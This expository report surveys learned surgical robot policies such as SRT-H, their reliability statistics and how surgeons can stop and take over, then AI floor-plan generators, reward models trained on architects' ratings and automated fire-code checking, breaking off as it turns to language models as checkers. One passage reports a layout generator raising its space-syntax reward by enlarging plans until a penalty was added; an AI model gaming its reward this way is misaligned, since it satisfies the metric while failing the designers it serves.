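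Soft tissue is harder because it moves when the robot touches it. In 2016 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched two ends of bowel together in a live pig, but it needed a large incision and a lot of human guidance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2022 a newer version worked through keyhole incisions in a live pig, again under human supervision (ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* calls this a first). The software proposed several suture plans, an operator chose one, and the robot sewed. STAR followed hand-written rules. It also relied on special equipment, including fluorescent markers on the tissue and an endoscope that could see them in near-infrared light and measure surfaces in three dimensions (*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*).

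### How SRT-H works

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) learns from recordings of people instead of following hand-written rules. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on pig gallbladders outside the body, using a research version of the da Vinci robot. SRT-H has two policies, which are programs that turn what a robot observes into its next action. The high-level policy gives instructions in words, and the low-level policy turns them into motion.

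Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes in the five most recent frames from the endoscope. It outputs the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a correction flag. The low-level policy receives only the corrective instruction if the flag is true, and only the task if it is false. It combines the task or instruction with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments' wrists, and outputs about two seconds of motion.

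In one of the team's videos, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once. The task is still to clip one tube, so repeating that instruction would give the low-level policy no information about the error. The corrective instruction instead specifies a small movement. Once the applier is in a better position, the flag can return to false and the task resumes.

The policies learned by imitation, through training to reproduce recorded human movements from the accompanying images. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents the training data, reports that the controls were operated by two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident. The recordings also contain the exact position of each instrument 30 times a second, which an ordinary video does not. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* instead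 describes the robot as having watched videos of surgeons.

If a policy trained only on good demonstrations misses a grasp by a few millimetres, the cameras show a scene that never occurred in training, and its next movement is likely to be worse. The research assistants therefore also started some recordings from deliberate failures, with a missed grasp or a misaligned gripper, and demonstrated how to recover. During training, the flag was true for these recoveries and false for the normal recordings.

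A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes these corrections as chances for the system to learn. The team can pair each spoken correction with the camera images from that moment and train the high-level policy further on these pairs. These examples are valuable because they come from mistakes the robot actually makes, rather than those people anticipated when staging failures.

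Kim and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by removing the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras and the further training on corrections, one at a time. They also tested a single network in place of the two policies. They conclude that splitting the system in two made it better at recovering from bad positions.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy is 97% accurate for the next task, 95% for the flag and 70% for the corrective instruction, which it picks from 18 kinds of movement. It makes 100 such decisions in five minutes of operating, so about five flags would be wrong. Most of these errors do little harm because a new instruction arrives three seconds later, but that is too late if the wrong instruction closes the scissors.

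### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders and then tested SRT-H on eight others. It completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a resting position. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

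That headline overstates the result, because the clipping and cutting phase is only part of a gallbladder removal, and people loaded every clip and changed the tools when the robot paused for them. Hansen and colleagues had also done the dissection themselves, clearing the tissue until they had the critical view of safety while a third robotic arm held the gallbladder nearly upright. They left out about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct, branched, or was otherwise abnormal.

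SRT-H depended heavily on this preparation because its tasks name the tubes by position. It clips a "left tube", typically the cystic duct, and then a "right tube". Someone had already checked that the two tubes were separate and were the right ones to clip. Without that check, a robot that reliably clips the left tube would also clip the common bile duct if it lay on the left. In the study of 252 bile duct injuries, surgeons usually made their mistake at this identification step.

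Eight successes in a row are also compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 31%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of eight consecutive successes is (1 − *p*)⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.31. The same calculation gives the number of consecutive successes needed to rule out lower failure rates.

| Operations in a row without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
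|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Bile duct injuries occur at a rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.7% in ordinary keyhole surgery, so showing that a robot is no worse would take hundreds or thousands of operations on living tissue, including cases with difficult anatomy.

Long sequences make high reliability harder to reach. If each of the 17 tasks succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them succeed together with probability 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%. For the whole sequence to succeed 99% of the time, each task would have to succeed 99.94% of the time. (In practice failures probably cluster in awkward gallbladders, which makes the overall rate somewhat better than the formula suggests.)

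Counting recoveries helps with this, because a task can go wrong at first and still end well. There were about 48 corrections across the eight gallbladders, or six on each, and none led to a failed operation. If one correction in ten led to failure, the chance of seeing no failures in 48 would be less than 1%. This is stronger evidence than the eight successes themselves, but it covers only the kinds of mistake that arise on a still, bloodless organ.

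The researchers also made a preliminary comparison between SRT-H and one expert surgeon. SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over shorter paths but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had modified the robot's tools to go through the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue afterwards. The comparison therefore measures movement and can't show whether the robot's clips would have held as well as the surgeon's.

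### Bone, video and robotic assistants in 2026

Robots already cut bone to a plan with great precision, so a learned policy has to offer some other advantage. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for a robot that adapts during a knee replacement instead of following a preset path. They trained a vision-language model on scans, tracking data and video from 21 operations. The model outputs commands to move, align or cut, and a filter blocks any cut that doesn't follow a valid alignment.

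ArthroCut made four of the six standard cuts successfully in all seven runs on artificial knees, and the other two in four runs each. Lu and colleagues report an average success rate of 86%, but a patient needs all six cuts. At most four of the seven runs can have had six good cuts, and if the failures fell in different runs, only one run had all six. The threshold for success was an average deviation of 1.5 millimetres from the plan. A small gap was visible under the implant on the shin bone. ArthroCut did much better than the general robot policies that the researchers retrained on the same data, but its results give no reason to prefer it to a robot that simply follows the plan.

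A shortage of training data is the main obstacle for robots that work on soft tissue. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get more data from video, which is plentiful but contains no record of the instruments' positions. Their software estimates each position by adjusting a computer model of the tool until it matches the picture. The estimates were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 for scissors, which is more than the width of the common bile duct. To limit the effect of these errors, the researchers mixed the video with accurate recordings from plastic models and gave the video half the weight in training.

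Chen and colleagues report that adding video substantially improved performance on real tissue. One test used gallbladders in which the duct and artery had swapped sides or the dissection was incomplete, conditions the SRT-H recordings avoided. However, the videos for the cutting task came from the same laboratory's pig organs, so the study provides little evidence about whether a robot can learn to cut ducts from recordings of human patients.

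*Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic assistant that holds the bowel for the surgeon. The surgeon points to a spot with an instrument, and the robot grasps the bowel there. It waits for the surgeon to take hold of the other end, then pulls the bowel straight and keeps it taut while the surgeon works. The robot learned this from 120 demonstrations. It needs no camera other than the endoscope, whereas SRT-H uses wrist cameras that are too bulky for keyhole ports.

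The assistant completed the task in 17 of 20 attempts on a plastic model and in 12 of 15 attempts on pig bowel outside the body, which was not in its training data. Its network has separate parts for separate phases of the task, and a standard policy without these parts succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Two general vision-language-action models, which produce robot movements from pictures and instructions, never succeeded. One of them began to pull before it had a grip. The researchers also tested the assistant in live pigs, but they describe those results as preliminary and give no success rate.

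General models may still have an advantage when the scene changes. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot had to follow and grasp a surgeon's thread. Changing the background cut the success rates of two specialized policies by 40 and 55 percentage points, while models with broad earlier training lost much less. Such large drops are worrying for surgery, where blood can change the scene in seconds. It is encouraging that SRT-H coped with red dye on the tissue, but dye does not keep flowing as blood can during an operation.

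### A live-animal test

The strongest test of a learned policy so far is *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, by Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul (2026). They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They then used a policy trained on these recordings to control two robotic arms that operated on four other rabbits, cutting the tissue with an electric current.

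The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to indicate the current phase (approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut). The policy completed the removal in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds each, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm began in an awkward position and safety software stopped it before the policy could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

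Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the arm's controller, not the learned policy. This distinction helps with repairing the system, but the surgeon had to take over either way. With three successes in four attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 75%.

The policy could carry out each phase but could not determine when to begin the next one, so the surgeon decided with a keypress when the robot would cut. The researchers had built software to recognize the phase from video, but during the operations its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, replacing the correct phase with the output of such software reduced the share of complete approaches from 81% to 25%.

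None of these learned policies operated on a patient. John McGrath, a surgeon who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, called the SRT-H results impressive but said clinical use was still years away, ZME Science reports.

### Stopping the robot and taking over

To intervene in time, a supervisor has to know what the robot is about to do. SRT-H's instructions help, since a surgeon who sees that the next task is a cut can object before the scissors move. But an instruction to cut the left tube doesn't show which structure the robot is treating as the left tube. An outline around the target on the screen would, so the surgeon could catch mistakes about anatomy as well as the order of tasks.

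The supervisor also needs enough time to react. Yee and colleagues limited their robot's speed to 50 millimetres a second. If a surgeon takes one second to notice an error and press a button, a tool moving at that speed will travel 50 millimetres, more than enough to cross the whole area where the ducts lie. Slowing the tool to 5 millimetres a second near the ducts would reduce that distance to 5 millimetres. Scissors that are already around a duct close too fast for anyone to stop them, so the robot should wait for approval before closing them.

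SRT-H accepts corrections by voice or touchscreen. Saying "move the left gripper closer to me" takes about two seconds, which is fast enough to correct a gripper hovering in the wrong place but too slow for an emergency, which needs a pedal or a button. ZME Science reports that the team is also working on uncertainty estimates, so that the robot could alert the surgeon when its uncertainty is high. This would give the surgeon more warning, provided the estimates are high in the cases where the robot is wrong.

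A surgical robot cannot stop safely at every point in a procedure. A bone mill can halt and withdraw, but a robot that freezes with a needle halfway through the bowel, or while pulling hard on the gallbladder, may cause injury if the patient breathes or moves. Letting go can also be dangerous if the gripper is holding a bleeding vessel closed. Designers therefore have to choose how the robot should stop during each step. In the SRT-H sequence, the tool returns to its resting position after each clip or cut, and the other arm stops pulling on the gallbladder. These returns would be natural points for a surgeon to inspect the work and take over if necessary.

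Electric cutting needs its own safeguards, because an instrument that stops moving can keep burning tissue. The rabbit system allowed current only if the policy's signal passed a threshold, the policy issued the command twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, and the system was armed. The operator also had to enable the current.

Finally, a surgeon must be ready to take over manually. The surgeon's controls have to match the current position of the instruments, or the tool may jump when the surgeon takes over. The right tool must also be on the arm. If an artery bleeds while the robot is holding scissors, a bedside assistant has to replace them with a clip applier or a gripper before the surgeon can stop the bleeding. The surgeon must also know what the robot has already clipped and cut, and must stay alert and in practice despite mostly watching.

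A surgical robot's success rate means much more when researchers also report how often a person stepped in and why. Video alone isn't enough to record this. In trials of a robotic endoscope, *EndoRSI* (2026) counted emergency stops separately from ordinary failures. Reviewers could not see in the videos when someone had pressed the stop button, so the researchers relied on notes taken during the trials.

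### Is autonomous surgery a good goal?

Axel Krieger, a senior member of the SRT-H team, argues that current robots have made some operations less invasive but have not really lowered complication rates below those of keyhole surgery. OODA Loop's *Surgical robots take step towards fully autonomous operations* quotes him as saying that this led the team to think about the next generation of robots. If robots that copy the surgeon's hand movements also copy the surgeon's mistakes, better results may require a robot that contributes some judgement.

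SRT-H automates clipping and cutting, which experienced surgeons already do well, and leaves people to identify the anatomy. Autonomy would reduce bile duct injuries only if the robot also became better than surgeons at telling the ducts apart. A system with that ability could provide much of the same benefit by warning the surgeon or setting a protective boundary while the surgeon still does the cutting.

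A stronger argument is that these robots could help people who can't get surgery at all. Hansen and colleagues cite a predicted shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons in the United States by 2030. A robot that needs a surgeon's full attention doesn't relieve this shortage, and one that also takes 41% longer makes it slightly worse. Robots would help if one surgeon could supervise several at once. Suppose a surgeon watches two, and each needs help 5% of the time at unrelated moments. Both would need help at once for 0.25% of the time, or about nine seconds an hour. An artery could easily start bleeding during those nine seconds, so a second surgeon would have to be close by.

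Autonomy could also make surgery more consistent, because robots don't get tired. An update could bring an improvement made in one hospital to every other hospital, but it could spread a flaw the same way. A surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, whereas a policy that makes errors on a particular kind of gallbladder would make them at every hospital using it, perhaps for months before anyone noticed the pattern.

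These arguments favour starting with tasks in which mistakes are easy to reverse. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, recommends automating camera control and tissue exposure first, because this relieves the surgeon of routine work without displacing surgical judgement. A camera that points the wrong way delays the operation by a few seconds. The bowel-holding assistant failed in three of 20 attempts on the plastic model, so a surgeon would have to step in on about one attempt in seven. That failure rate may be tolerable for a robot that holds tissue gently, but not for one that cuts a duct.

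## AI-generated building layouts and the architect's choices

An architect, unlike a surgeon watching a robot, has time to study a generated floor plan and reject or redraw it. It is harder to notice what is wrong with a tidy-looking plan, or to think of a better one that the software didn't generate.

The Royal Institute of British Architects reported in 2025 that over half of practices use AI in their projects, according to *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026). That figure covers more than layout generators, and the share that generate floor plans is probably much smaller. *HI-TAM, a hybrid intelligence framework for training and adoption* (2024), a study by Autodesk and Aarhus University, includes an earlier survey of 41 architects, engineers and managers at an industry conference. Of these, 26% did not use generative AI at work, 43% were just starting and 31% had at least some experience. They had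 volunteered for a workshop on generative AI, so they were probably keener on it than most of their colleagues.

### Three ways to produce a layout

Search software tries many arrangements and keeps those that best meet a list of written goals. In the HI-TAM prototype, which lays out office floors, the architect supplies the outline, the rooms and the goals, such as having the lunch space close to a meeting room. A hand-written function scores each goal from 0 to 1, and the plan's score is the average. The software places the rooms one at a time in random order, putting each where it best satisfies the goals given the rooms already placed. It repeats this in other orders to produce other plans. The method is fast, but a room placed early can take the spot that a later one needed.

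A model trained on existing plans learns which rooms usually go where, so nobody has to write the goals down. The architect supplies the building's outline, a diagram of which rooms should connect, or both. Mostafavi, van Engelenburg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Floor plan generation* that models given only the diagram tend to get the connections right but fail to account for the shape and size of the site. HouseDiffusion, a widely used model, starts with room corners in random positions and moves them step by step until they form a plan.

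Some systems use language models so that architects can describe what they want in words. The system in *Text-to-Layout* (2025) drafts floor plans from a written description, as a starting point for the architect. Other systems use the language model for only part of the work. In *Intelligent Co-Design* (Lim and Dai, 2025), the language model writes rules such as "nightstand placed next to the bed", and a search program then positions the furniture. *From Automation to Intelligence*, which Zhong, Li and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, describes an assistant that edits a three-dimensional model by choosing from a fixed list of commands, such as resizing a block or changing a roof.

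### How weights change the ranking

Software that compares plans on several qualities needs to combine the scores, usually as a weighted sum. Suppose it has scored three flats from 0 to 10 on daylight, short walking distances and usable area. One architect gives these qualities weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Flat | Daylight | Walking | Area | Total with daylight weighted most | Total with walking weighted most |
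|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The ranking reverses even though the flats are the same. Flat A might suit someone who works at home all day, and flat C someone who walks with difficulty. Measuring daylight more accurately would not settle which need matters more, so choosing the weights is part of the design.

Flat B comes second both times, and no set of weights can put it first. The average of A's and C's scores is 6.5, 6.5 and 6, which is at least as good as B on every quality, so either A or C always has a higher total than B. But an architect might well prefer B because it has no serious weakness. A rule that no score may fall below 5 would leave only B. The decision to add up the scores is therefore a design judgement, as is the choice of weights.

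Some weights are easy to miss. The HI-TAM prototype averages over goals, so an architect who enters five goals about meeting rooms and one about the lunch space has given meeting rooms five times the weight. Converting distances into points also sets weights. If a 10-metre walk scores 9 and a 20-metre walk scores 4, someone has decided that the extra ten metres are worth five points.

### FloorPlan-LLaMa: learning from architects' ratings

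Some qualities of a plan are hard to write as a formula, so researchers have tried to learn them from architects' opinions. For *FloorPlan-LLaMa*, Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 24,000 home layouts. Of these, 14,000 came from RPLAN, a widely used collection of Chinese apartment plans, and 2,000 came from each of five generators.

Twenty-five experts in architectural design rated the plans, and four others checked the ratings. Five people scored each plan from 1 to 10 for functionality, flow and overall quality. Functionality covers whether the home has the right rooms in a sensible arrangement. Flow covers how people move through the home and how private it is, such as whether the main bedroom is away from the shared areas.

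Yin and colleagues sorted the plans into 165 types by the rooms they contained, and 63% of the types scored below 5. They conclude that RPLAN contains many unreasonable plans, which a generator trained to imitate it would learn to reproduce.

They then trained a reward model, which predicts the architects' opinion. It takes in a plan, a text description and one of the three criteria, and outputs a score *S*. Training uses pairs of plans, and the predicted probability that the architects prefer plan 1 to plan 2 is:

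*P* = exp(*S*₁) / (exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if plan 1's score is one unit higher. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the architects' ratings as closely as possible.

The generator, FP-LLaMa, turns the image of a plan into a sequence of codes and learns to predict them in order, much as a language model predicts words. In the last stage of training, it produces several plans for the same description, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely.

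| Generator | Functionality | Flow | Overall | FID (lower means closer to the reference images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HouseGAN++ | 5.83 | 5.04 | 5.89 | 23.72 |
| HouseDiffusion | 5.88 | 6.13 | 6.34 | 17.71 |
| FP-LLaMa without architects' feedback | 6.27 | 5.91 | 6.31 | 15.92 |
| FP-LLaMa with architects' feedback | 7.18 | 6.53 | 6.62 | 16.72 |

The feedback improved all three quality scores, while FID, a measure of image similarity, got slightly worse. But the quality scores come from the same reward model that guided the training, so they were likely to rise whether or not the plans became more usable. The gains were smaller when the generator worked from a written brief. In that case, the overall score rose from 7.08 to 7.25, compared with 7.12 for Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model.

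A review by people who had not taken part in the ratings is better evidence. Eight doctoral students in architecture and five professional architects scored 150 sets of plans. They gave the version trained on feedback the highest average score and chose it as their favourite most often. Their scores for it had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on the ten-point scale, so either the reviewers' judgements or the plans themselves varied a good deal. The reviewers judged pictures, and nobody used the generator on a real project. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't fully capture structural feasibility or energy use, and that complying with building codes remains difficult in complex buildings such as hospitals.

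### Adding rules to learned preferences

FLOORA, which Autodesk Research presented in September 2026, combines architects' preferences with automatic checks. It is a small language model that lays out whole floors of apartment buildings, including flats, corridors and the cores that hold stairs and lifts. It writes each space as a list of corner positions on a 10-centimetre grid.

*FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was first trained on synthetic plans. Its results were often weak, with recurring problems in circulation, core placement and flat proportions. Practising architects then rated and ranked four candidate plans for each building outline and edited the best one. This produced about 10,000 corrected plans for the model to imitate and 90,000 pairs for training a reward model.

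In the final stage, the model's reward is a weighted sum of the learned preference score and several rule-based scores. The rule-based scores measure, for example, whether spaces stay inside the outline without overlapping and whether enough flats reach a minimum size. The researchers compress the preference score to between −1 and 1 so that it can't dominate the rule-based scores. They still have to choose the weights, as in the example of the three flats.

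Human evaluators picked FLOORA's plan as the best in 89.3% of comparisons with other models. The company that built FLOORA also ran the test, and a plan can be the best of several generated plans without being good enough to build.

### Why similar images can hide unusable plans

A measure that counts changed pixels can score a harmless change to a floor plan as a larger error than one that makes a room unusable. Suppose a plan is an image of 256 by 256 pixels, each covering a 5-centimetre square. The only door to the bathroom is 90 centimetres wide in a wall 10 centimetres thick, so it takes up 36 of the 65,536 pixels. Walling it up changes 0.05% of the image and makes the bathroom unusable. Moving a 4-metre wall sideways by 10 centimetres changes 320 pixels, about nine times as many, but the residents might never notice.

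FID compares statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of a reference set, so a few missing doors hardly affect it. If the reference set contains bad plans, a generator can improve its FID by producing similar ones.

Good plans can also get low similarity scores. A mirror image of a flat may work just as well as the original but overlap with it poorly. Mostafavi and colleagues found that overlap scores and human ratings disagreed when they tested two generators on Swiss apartment buildings. The model that colours in pixels had an average overlap of 0.38 with the real plans, compared with 0.22 for the model that positions the corners of rooms. But people with an architectural background rated the second model higher, at an average of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for the first.

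Only fourteen people rated plans for that comparison, and the researchers dropped four who misjudged real plans included as a check. Eight of the remaining ten scored the second model higher. If each had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Agreement among the raters was mostly low, but the result at least shows that a higher overlap score can't replace an architect's opinion.

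*Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how rooms connect, using space syntax, a theory that relates a room's use to its position in the whole network of rooms. In a flat where the living room opens onto four other rooms that have no other doors, the living room is on average 1 step from the other rooms, while each of those is on average 1.75 steps from the rest. If the bathroom and living room swap places, every room is still reachable, but people have to cross the bathroom to get from one room to another.

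Jiang and colleagues found that shared spaces such as living rooms were the most accessible in four collections of real homes from 15 countries. Shared spaces were also the most accessible in plans generated by HouseDiffusion, but their typical lead over other kinds of space was 46% smaller than in real plans. Further training on a space-syntax score narrowed the gap in all five generators tested. However, when training rewarded only the living room's lead, a generator could raise its score by making the plans larger, so the researchers had to add a penalty for extra area.

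### Architects at work with generators

In the second part of the HI-TAM study, eight architects with 3 to 16 years of experience each laid out an office floor with the search prototype. They marked what they liked or disliked in a plan, picked reasons from a list, and asked for new plans that took those reasons into account.

One architect called the first plans completely random, was "a bit impressed" by the third round, and stopped after the fourth because the plans had mostly stopped improving. The list limited other architects. One could not express a concern about escape routes, and another could not ask for better circulation. A third saw that the software was following the stated goals but said "the plans are all still crazy". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the architects would have done better or worse without the tool.

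Newer studies use ordinary language instead of the list of reasons, but most haven't tested it on experienced architects. Zhong and colleagues had six architecture students and two early-career professionals work with their assistant on three small buildings. The participants accepted all of its suggestions for a community centre, 87.5% for a lakeside house and 62.5% for a night-time kiosk. After about the fourth round, the assistant tended to repeat itself or contradict earlier decisions. For the house, it kept recommending a wooden style that it had already applied.

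In a separate test, 20 senior students and junior practitioners judged design suggestions without knowing whether they came from a person or the AI. They guessed the source correctly 63.5% of the time. They rated the human suggestions higher and more consistently, and gave a notable share of the AI suggestions the lowest possible score. An architect who trusts the AI's suggestions because they sound professional would therefore accept some bad ones.

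Lim and Dai surveyed 53 people about their furniture-layout system, and 77% were satisfied with how it let them take part in the design. Only seven of the 53 were design professionals, and five of those seven said they would choose the system for a real project. Some designers wanted less automation, with AI handling only the repetitive tasks.

*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) recorded what people typed during a design exercise. The 16 participants with generative AI averaged 9.4 prompts each, while the 17 in the control group averaged 4.7 searches of an architecture website. Only about one prompt in nine picked out an earlier idea and asked for more like it. The participants seem to have used the AI more to find new ideas than to refine existing ones.

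### Choosing, editing and correcting in words

Choosing among generated plans is quick, but it works only if at least one of them is good. If one generated plan in ten is workable and the plans are independent, a set of four has a 34% chance of containing a workable plan, and a set of twenty has an 88% chance. In practice the chances are probably lower, because plans from one generator tend to share its faults. The architect also has to read all twenty plans carefully enough to find the good one.

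Editing a plan is slower than choosing one, but it lets the architect create layouts the generator didn't offer. An edit, such as moving a wall, also records exactly what the architect wanted, whereas a ranking shows only which plan the architect preferred. For this reason, FLOORA used both, with edited plans as examples to imitate and rankings to train the reward model.

Clients as well as architects can correct a layout by describing the change in words. However, the software can misinterpret the request, or interpret it correctly and carry it out wrongly. When Zhong and colleagues' assistant suggested adjusting the proportion of openings on a south façade, the command that followed did something irrelevant or nothing at all. An architect therefore has to check the building model after each change, because the assistant's description of the change may not match it.

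These methods work better in combination. One HI-TAM participant wanted to lock the good part of a plan and regenerate the rest. *FloorPlan-DeepSeek (FPDS)* (2025) proposes a generator that adds one room at a time, so the user can change a room before the next one depends on it. In *Breaking the Midas Spell*, Wan, Tang and colleagues (2024) also argue for working in stages, after a study in which 12 novices designed spaces while experimenters played the part of the AI. They recommend letting users return to earlier versions, which would help when a conversation has drifted from the original goal.

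### Common defects and who repaired them

| Defect | Example | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked door | A nightstand stood in the doorway of an 8-square-metre bedroom (Lim and Dai) | A user, through feedback to the system |
| Pinched route | An armchair narrowed the way into a living room (Lim and Dai) | A user, by having the armchair removed |
| Badly connected room | People had to walk through the living room, kitchen and bathroom to reach a bedroom (Yin and colleagues) | Nobody; architects listed it as a typical fault |
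| Misplaced room | The reception area was far from the office entrance (HI-TAM) | Nobody during the test; the architect noticed but could not tell the software |
| Lost context | The assistant suggested a style it had already applied (Zhong and colleagues) | The software did not correct itself, so the user had to notice |

The architect spotted the misplaced reception area, but the reasons the software offered did not include this fault. The architect could only say it aloud, and the same fault came back in a later round.

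Lim and Dai's repairs look effective, but the evidence is limited. For each of three rooms, they compared one layout made with user feedback to one made without it. A language model scored the layouts, and its evaluations were nonsensical until the researchers gave it a list of good and bad signs. The bedroom's score for circulation rose from 4 to 6 out of 10. The repair that cleared a doorway is more convincing than the score because anyone can see the result.

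A generator that receives only a building's outline has no information about its surroundings, such as a noisy road on one side and a park on another. It may place the bedrooms beside the road, and the plan will still look sensible on its own. The architect has to supply the site information beforehand or check the plan against the site afterwards.

### Do generators widen the choice or narrow it?

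AI-generated layouts may widen an architect's choices because software can draw dozens of plans in the time an architect takes to sketch a few, and some will be surprising. One HI-TAM participant liked a plan that made visitors pass through the reception area, a feature the architect had not asked for. *Gen-AI-tecture* cites a 2023 study in which students using AI image tools produced more innovative concepts than students using traditional methods, although those tools make pictures rather than floor plans.

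The opposing argument is that all these plans come from a limited range. A search selects plans that do well on whatever its score measures, while a trained model tends to reproduce what is common in its data. Training on average ratings may narrow the range further, because a plan that half the architects love and half dislike gets a middling score. Even a well-founded standard may apply only locally. Jiang and colleagues based theirs on Chinese apartments and caution that other places need their own, since the advantage of the living room varies between collections.

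An architect using a layout generator may look at more plans than before but fewer kinds of plan. Twenty layouts with the same central corridor, for example, represent only one idea about how to organize the building. Researchers could test this by counting how many different patterns of connected rooms architects consider with and without a generator, which would be more informative than counting plans.

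The architect can narrow the range too. Another HI-TAM participant kept pushing the software towards an office they had designed before, and admitted to being biased. The software met 57% of this architect's 30 goals, which were specific and tended to conflict, and 70% of the 27 goals set by the participant who had welcomed the unexpected reception route. Two people are too few to show that openness caused the difference, and a plan that meets more of its stated goals isn't necessarily better.

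## Checking AI-assisted building designs for safety

Many faults in generated layouts are merely inconvenient, such as an armchair in front of a door, which people can move. But a missing exit can kill people, and they may not notice that it is missing until there is a fire.

An escape route can be unsafe because a room is too far from an exit, or because the way out passes through a place where fires spread easily. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an office tenant who wants people to escape through a locked storeroom that holds paper and solvents. Even a well-placed door is dangerous if it opens inwards, because a crowd pressing against it can hold it shut.

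Fire separation relies on walls, floors and doors that hold back fire and smoke for a set time. If a generator deletes the wall around a stair to open up the plan, smoke can fill the only way down. The load path is the chain of slabs, beams, columns and foundations that carries a building's weight to the ground. A layout that shifts a column on one floor can leave the column above without support. Stairs can be too narrow or lack headroom, and a route that works for most people can be unusable in a wheelchair. Several of these faults don't show on any single floor plan.

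### How automated code checking works

Automated building-code checking needs more information than a picture of the plan provides. A building information model (BIM) supplies it by storing each wall, door and room as an object with a label, dimensions and links to other objects. Someone translates a clause of the code into a test. The program then finds the objects that the clause covers, measures the relevant geometry, such as the clear width of a door, and compares it with the limit. It passes or flags each object.

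Lengths measured on a plan can be wrong when a floor slopes. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that a parking bay must be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. One of its test models has a 5.05-metre-long bay on a floor that slopes by 25 degrees. Seen from above, the bay is only about 4.6 metres long, so a program that measures the plan wrongly rejects it.

Other rules depend on a chain of facts. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a fire code in which the number of exit doors depends on how many people a room can hold, which is its area divided by a floor area per person. A warehouse of 80 square metres, at 30 square metres per person, holds three people and needs one door. A restaurant of the same size, at 1 square metre per person, holds 80 people and needs two doors. If the building model still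 labels the restaurant as a warehouse, the program passes it with only one door, even if it measures the area correctly.

### One escape rule, measured four ways

English fire guidance uses two measures of the distance to the nearest storey exit. According to Designing Buildings' *Direct distance*, the direct distance ignores internal walls, except those around protected stairs, while the travel distance is how far a person would have to walk. Designers may use direct distances if they apply for approval before they know the internal layout.

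Suppose a partition divides a floor 16 metres long and 8 metres deep into two square rooms. The only exit is in the bottom right corner of the floor, and the doorway in the partition is 6 metres up from the bottom wall. Assume nobody may be more than 18 metres from the exit, and ignore the width of doors and bodies.

The farthest point from the exit in a straight line is the top left corner, at √(16² + 8²), or 17.9 metres, so the plan passes by that measure. But a person in the bottom left corner has to walk up to the doorway and back down to the exit. Each leg is √(8² + 6²), or 10 metres, so the walk is 20 metres and the plan fails.

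| How the program measures | Doorway 6 m up | Doorway 4 m up |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the farthest point | 17.9 m, pass | 17.9 m, pass |
| Shortest walk from the farthest point | 20.0 m, flag | 17.9 m, pass |
| Shortest walk from the centre of the left room | 14.5 m, pass | 12.9 m, pass |
| Walk from the farthest point, moving only along or across the floor | 28.0 m, flag | 24.0 m, flag |

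Only the method in the second row applies the rule correctly. A program can find the shortest walk by linking every pair of corners and doorways that have a clear line between them, then searching for the shortest chain of links. Starting from the centre of the room wrongly passes the original plan, and allowing only right-angled moves wrongly fails the repaired one. The repair is also sensitive to the doorway's position, because moving the doorway down to 2 metres puts the top left corner 18.2 metres from the exit.

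A generated layout includes the partitions, so there is no longer a reason to measure distance in a straight line. The method of measurement is part of the rule, and HSE's *Approved Document B* (2026), a proposed text of the English guidance, has an appendix on how to measure.

### Language models as checkers

Language models can answer questions about a code, judge a building model themselves, or write a program that does the judging.

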